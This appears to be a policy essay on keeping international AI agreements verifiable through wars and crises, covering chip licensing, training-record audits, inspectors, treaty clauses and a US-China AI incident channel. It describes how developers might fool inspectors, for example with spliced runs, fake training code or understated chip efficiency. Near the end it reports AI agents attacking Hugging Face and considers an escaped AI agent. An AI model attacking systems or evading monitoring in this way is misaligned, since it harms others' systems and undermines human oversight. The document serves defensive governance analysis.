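Returning inspectors would probably begin with the training records, including checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that a developer saves partway through a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips also log small snapshots of the weights as they work, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's checkpoints, data and settings. This works only if the chips kept logging during the gap and the developer kept the checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

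*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how an inspector can test the records by choosing two neighbouring checkpoints at random and repeating the training between them. Suppose a run of 10^26 FLOP has 1,000 equal segments and the developer has faked 5 per cent of them. Repeating ten segments would take 1,000 trusted chips about a month and have a 40 per cent chance of including a fake one. Repeating 50 would raise the chance to 92 per cent, but would take five months or five times as many chips.

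A developer could still fake a training record that passes inspection. It might splice together parts of different runs, so that only the joins are false, and a random sample would probably miss them. A better defence is to run tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. The developer might also submit code that loads finished weights while appearing to train. An inspector can make this harder by requiring a random order for the training data, but not in reinforcement learning, where the model generates data as it trains. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. Even perfect records of one run do not rule out another run that the developer never disclosed.

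To rule that out, the developer has to account for the chips' time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the declared jobs should add up to the data centre's full capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the developer need only account for enough chip-hours that the rest could not fit a large training run. With the 100,000 chips, even 10 per cent of the chip-hours in a 120-day gap would allow about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

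Even if the meters kept working and nobody brought in a generator, power data are a poor guide to how much useful work the chips did. Suppose the developer declares a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP and says it took all 120 days at 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed. If the chips actually achieved 50 per cent, the run took 72 days, leaving 48 days, enough for a secret run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The meters might show little difference between the two cases. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume high efficiency, so that a cheat gains nothing by understating it. But if inspectors assumed 50 per cent, an honest developer that achieved only 30 per cent would appear to be hiding 40 per cent of its chip time.

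*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable leaving a site to compute hashes of all the traffic. An inspector could later pick a hash, demand the matching data and check it. If a developer had sent secret weights out over the cables, it would have to hand over the evidence or explain why it could not. The hashes would not reveal a drive that somebody carried out by hand, and they are useless if the developer can plausibly say that the matching data burned. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that an inspector needs this kind of evidence about individual jobs, because an inspector can learn little from totals alone about what a developer did.

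Interviews need no equipment, so they are the method most likely to be available after a war. They rely on the difficulty of keeping many people quiet, and Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The researchers suggest privately showing employees the relevant parts of the developer's declaration and asking whether these match what they know. To protect informants, a developer would have to send all kinds of staff on regular visits to the inspectors' office, so that no visitor stood out.

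A small, loyal team could still deceive inspectors, and such a team would be easier to assemble if AI agents did more of the engineering. After a war, some witnesses would have fled or been drafted, and others might face prison for discussing military work. But inspectors can also interview people outside the declared sites, such as builders, electricians and chip dealers, one of whom may know of a data centre missing from the inventory.

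## Monitoring and agreements designed to survive a crisis

If engineers and negotiators planned for gaps in monitoring, inspectors would have far less to reconstruct afterward. That planning starts with the chips, because designers have to decide what a monitored chip will do when monitoring stops.

### When a chip cannot reach its licensing body

Several proposals would let an AI chip run only while it holds a valid licence. In a simple version, the licence is a short file with a regulator's digital signature. The chip checks the signature against a key that its maker built in, and runs until the licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents such licences as a way for rival countries to gain confidence that both are following the same safety rules.

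Suppose each chip in the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier needs a new licence every 30 days, and a war cuts off the regulator. If the chips fail closed, they stop within 30 days, so a secret training run could reach only about 10^26 FLOP. But a hospital's diagnostic software and any safety tests running on the same chips would stop too. Even an owner who had obeyed every rule until then would want to bypass the licence, because a foreign body would have switched off its computers during a war. An enemy could also cause the shutdown by bombing the licensing office.

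If the chips fail open, meaning they keep running when the connection is lost, the hospital keeps its software and the owner has no grievance, but the monitor can't see how the chips are being used. An owner who wanted to escape monitoring would also have a reason to cut the cable and blame the war.

The better choice depends on how likely the owner is to misuse a gap. Let p be that probability, H the harm if it happens, and C the cost of shutting down an honest owner. Stopping the chips is better when:

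p × H > (1 − p) × C

Stopping is better once p is above 10 per cent if H is nine times C, or above 50 per cent if H and C are equal. The harm is much greater at a site that could train a frontier model than at one that only runs a hospital's software, so an agreement might reasonably make the largest training clusters fail closed and let everything else fail open. Inspectors would have to sort the sites before a crisis, since every owner would want the looser rule.

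Governments have accepted fail-closed equipment even for nuclear weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use one without a code from higher command. But the United States held those codes itself. Under an AI agreement, a foreign or international body would hold the codes, and few governments would accept that for computers they expected to need in a war.

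### Grace periods, reduced capacity and sealed logs

Designers could also choose an option between stopping and carrying on. The table shows the most training the same cluster could do during a 120-day loss of contact if its licences were renewed just beforehand.

| Design | Most training possible | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Continues |
| 30-day licence, then a 30-day grace period | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP | Stops on day 60 |
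| 30-day licence, then a tenth of normal capacity | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Slows sharply on day 30 |
| 30-day licence, fail-closed | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Stops on day 30 |
| 7-day licence, fail-closed | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Stops on day 7 |

A grace period gives both sides time to repair a cable or find new staff. It suits short outages, but most of the gaps in weapons inspections described earlier lasted years.

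Reduced capacity looks more promising, because the site could keep its most urgent services running. But a tenth of this cluster is still equivalent to 10,000 chips, enough to run about 20,000 AI agents. A more selective design would slow the links between chips instead of the chips. Training relies on those links much more than answering users does, though better methods of training over slow connections would gradually weaken the restriction.

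A licence could instead cover a fixed amount of computing. The regulator wouldn't have to be online, because someone could carry the licences to the site on a drive. A neutral country could hold a sealed reserve of licences for use in a war. The reserve would have to be small, because three months' worth for this cluster would allow a secret run of about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if the owner got hold of it.

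Sealed local logs record what the chips did so that inspectors can read it later. They do not limit training, and they are of little use if the owner can refuse to hand them over. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iran. When Iran reduced the IAEA's access in February 2021, it let the agency's cameras keep running but held on to the recordings, promising to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. That June, cameras at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj were damaged in what Iran called sabotage, and the recording medium from one of them was missing. When Iran took down 27 cameras a year later, the agency still had not seen the recordings.

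Many of the parts for these designs already exist. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) points out that iPhones have hardware that blocks unauthorised apps, and that Google remotely checks whether the chips in its data centres have been compromised. A regulator could probably add a basic licence to existing AI chips within a year by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. The chips would need certain security features, which the H100 appears to have, according to Nvidia's public documents. But no regulator is known to license AI chips this way, so the grace periods and reduced capacity described here are still proposals.

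Tampering is the unsolved problem. Someone with physical access to a chip could defeat a licence added by firmware alone, although the attack might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. In an earlier report, CNAS suggested making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves a permanent mark. That could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but a crisis may prevent those visits. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) therefore aims for chips that could resist even a government's attempts to tamper with them. No one has shown that this is possible, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists it among the open challenges.

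### What the verification proposals leave open

The most detailed proposals for checking AI agreements cover technology in much more depth than war. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate devices such as network taps and power sensors, and three rely on people such as whistleblowers. If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation and the layers were fully independent, all six would miss it less than one time in a thousand.

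A war could disable most of the layers at once, just as the attacks on Amazon's Gulf sites disabled zones that were supposed to fail independently. If only one layer were left, the chance of missing the violation would return to 30 per cent. A whistleblower programme is the layer most likely to survive, since an engineer can carry a warning across a border when inspectors cannot visit. Baker and colleagues include an appendix on storing sensitive data for later checks, but no chapter on war or withdrawal.

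In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but still conclude that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, some of them with existing hardware. Other agreements would need a large investment in monitoring equipment. This is a serious weakness in a crisis, because countries are unlikely to let each other install the equipment during a war.

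*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, goes furthest on emergency action because it allows force as a last resort. It would also ban research that threatens to make the agreement harder to verify, which could slow the rate at which new training methods undermine monitoring. But the United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the treaty, so a war between them would split the body that has to judge the evidence. A country might also shut inspectors out simply because it was under attack. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

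Two papers from 2024 had already identified part of this gap. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and *Governing dual-use technologies*, which drew lessons from past security agreements, both left to future work how to respond proportionately to a violation. Gan's 2026 model of an ageing pause is a reason to revisit any answer regularly, since a grace period that was safe when governments signed the agreement may be too long three years later.

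Chips that enforced the rules themselves would need the fewest visits from inspectors. The FlexHEG report proposes open designs that every party could examine, with rules they had all agreed on. But if both governments had to approve any rule change, a war would freeze the rules, including any mistakes in them.

### Notice periods and wartime clauses

An agreement could require a government to give notice before it leaves, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with its three-month notice period. The notice period gives inspectors time to make a last full count of the chips while they still have the right to enter, and it gives other governments time to respond. A government could complete a large training run in three months, so the limits on training have to remain in force until the notice period ends.

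Requiring notice of withdrawal helps when a government openly decides to leave an agreement, but not when it cheats in secret. A government can also suspend its participation without using the withdrawal clause, as Russia did with New START. An AI agreement could therefore set rules for suspension too. It could let a host postpone visits to a site under attack, while requiring it to keep the logs, leave the monitoring equipment running and admit inspectors within a set number of days after the fighting there stops.

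A clause in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 would be worth copying in an AI agreement. A country can normally leave the conventions a year after giving notice, but if it is at war, its departure does not take effect until there is peace. A similar clause would stop a government from using a war to escape its duties under the AI agreement. It would not force a country to let inspectors in, as the IAEA's position in Iran shows, but it would at least settle in advance the kind of legal argument that Iran and the agency have been having since 2025.

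### Inspectors from neutral countries

A host that suspects its rival's inspectors of scouting targets for attack might accept inspectors from a country outside the conflict. The Korean armistice of 1953 relied on such inspectors to check its limits on the weapons each side could bring into Korea, and sent teams from Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia to ports on both sides. The American-led UN Command complained that the North was obstructing inspections while it rearmed, and in 1956 made the teams leave the South. The teams in the North were withdrawn too. Swiss and Swedish officers still serve at the border, but they no longer check weapons at the ports.

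A country can also stop being accepted as neutral when its neutrality is needed. In 2022 Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia, but Russia refused, saying Switzerland had given up its neutrality by joining the sanctions against it. Neutral countries able to inspect AI would be even harder to find, because few countries outside the American and Chinese spheres have the necessary experts, and almost all of them buy their chips from one of the two sides. A mixed team, with some members chosen by each rival, would be easier to staff than a neutral one, though its members might disagree about what they had found.

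Inspectors of any nationality would need legal protection. In early December 2026 the United States warned companies that they might face risks under new Chinese regulations for checking their supply chains, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. Washington also warned that China might restrict some managers and employees from entering or leaving the country. China replied that the regulations were not aimed at any particular country. An agreement on counting chips would have to exempt inspectors from such rules and from sanctions, because inspectors tracing a chip would ask suppliers the same questions as a firm checking its supply chain.

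### Copies of records abroad

Keeping copies of the records in another country would preserve them if a fire or missile strike destroyed the originals. It would also stop the owner from withholding the only copy, as Iran did with the camera recordings. The owner's main objection would be that the records contain trade secrets and might help an attacker.

The owner could meet part of that objection by sending out only a cryptographic hash of the logs. A hash of a whole site's logs takes 32 bytes, so hourly hashes total 768 bytes a day, little enough to send by radio if the cables are down. Returning inspectors could use the hashes to check whether anyone had changed the logs, but not to recover lost ones. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the log was accurate when it was first written.

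Full encrypted copies would solve the problem of loss. To prevent the country storing them from reading them, the key could be split between the owner, the inspectorate and a neutral court, with any two parts enough to open the file. The inspectorate and the court could then read the logs even if the owner refused to help, which is the purpose of the arrangement but also why an owner might not agree to it. Many companies would accept it more readily for chip inventories and job records than for model weights, which would be far more damaging if they leaked.

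### Limits on emergency powers at home

International arrangements would not protect an evaluator whose own government made a project secret. One domestic safeguard is a sunset clause, which ends an emergency power on a fixed date unless the legislature votes to keep it. By contrast, ending an American emergency today requires enough votes in Congress to override a veto.

Legislatures often renew such powers. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the others, which lapsed in 2020. A sunset clause can also be too slow for AI. Even a 30-day limit would give the 100,000-chip cluster time to reach 10^26 FLOP. A useful clause would therefore also cover models that the government trained under the emergency power, for example by requiring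 it to show them to a civilian evaluator afterwards.

Legislators with access to secrets could monitor a classified project while it is under way. American law already lets the president limit reports of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress and its intelligence committees. But these leaders may not understand what they hear, and they cannot ask anyone who does. After a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly assess it without advice from staff or outside experts. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as a record of his concerns, but the programme continued.

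Congress could reduce that problem by giving the legislators a few technical advisers and granting security clearances to those advisers and some outside evaluators in peacetime. The advisers and evaluators still could not tell the public what they saw, and they might become reluctant to criticise officials who could withdraw their clearance. A right to report to a court or to a full committee in closed session would let them raise serious warnings.

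### The hotline of 1963

Crises can also lead governments to create safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took around 12 hours to reach Washington and be translated. His offer to remove the missiles went out over Moscow radio because ordinary diplomatic channels were too slow. In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct communications link, which entered service on 30 August.

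The hotline was a pair of teleprinter connections, not a telephone. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were heading towards a damaged American ship near the fighting. In 1971 the two countries added a duty to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. An AI incident channel would need a similar duty.

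The same crisis also led to an improvised inspection. Fidel Castro refused to let UN inspectors into Cuba to check that the missiles had gone, so Soviet crews uncovered missiles on the decks of their ships, where American aircraft and warships could see them. This worked because missiles are large and can be counted at sea. Inspectors could watch chips leave a country in the same way, but they couldn't confirm by looking at a ship that a government had given up a model's weights.

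The missile crisis is a hopeful but selective example. It frightened both governments and ended without a war between them, whereas inspectors in Iraq and Iran lost access as bombing began. The hotline also carried only messages and gave neither government a right to see the other's weapons, so it is better evidence that a crisis can improve communication than that it can improve inspection.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

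The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments published nearly identical texts. The White House referred to a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council to one for "AI incidents". At the same time, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

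The announcement left most of the practical decisions for later. In October, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-linked Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, listed some of them: the two sides had to define a major risk, decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and agree what would happen if one side failed to report. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries were establishing the channel and also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

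The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government is known to have announced since then that the channel is working, so as of early December it is best described as an agreed plan.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows why. OpenAI's agents attacked it from 11 to 13 July 2026, but the company did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). American officials could not have used a hotline to give a useful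 warning during that week because they would not have known what to report.

Such a channel could help most when an operator cannot tell an accident from sabotage. A denial sent after an attack would be weak evidence, since a guilty government would deny it too. An early warning would be more believable. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped and might reach Chinese networks, it would be admitting a failure and revealing information it would rather keep secret. It would have little reason to do that if the attack were deliberate. But officials might delay the warning to avoid admitting the failure or revealing the information. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

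The record of military hotlines between the United States and China is discouraging. China suspended one in August 2022 after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore the suspended hotline but have made little use of it since. Beijing appears to treat contact partly as something to withhold when it is angry, which is when Washington most wants the line open.

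Military contacts between the US and China have recently improved. Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and the two navies held talks on safety at sea later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so a future government could easily dispute what it covered.

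The AI talks may be more fragile than the military ones because the two countries hold them within their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place during trade consultations. This arrangement gives the AI talks senior attention, since Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead both, but it also exposes them to disputes over tariffs and chips. Moving the channel to a permanent office with technical staff, and testing it every day as the Americans and Soviets tested theirs, would make it less dependent on the trade truce. Beijing could still stop answering, but the Americans would find out from a missed test message rather than during an incident.
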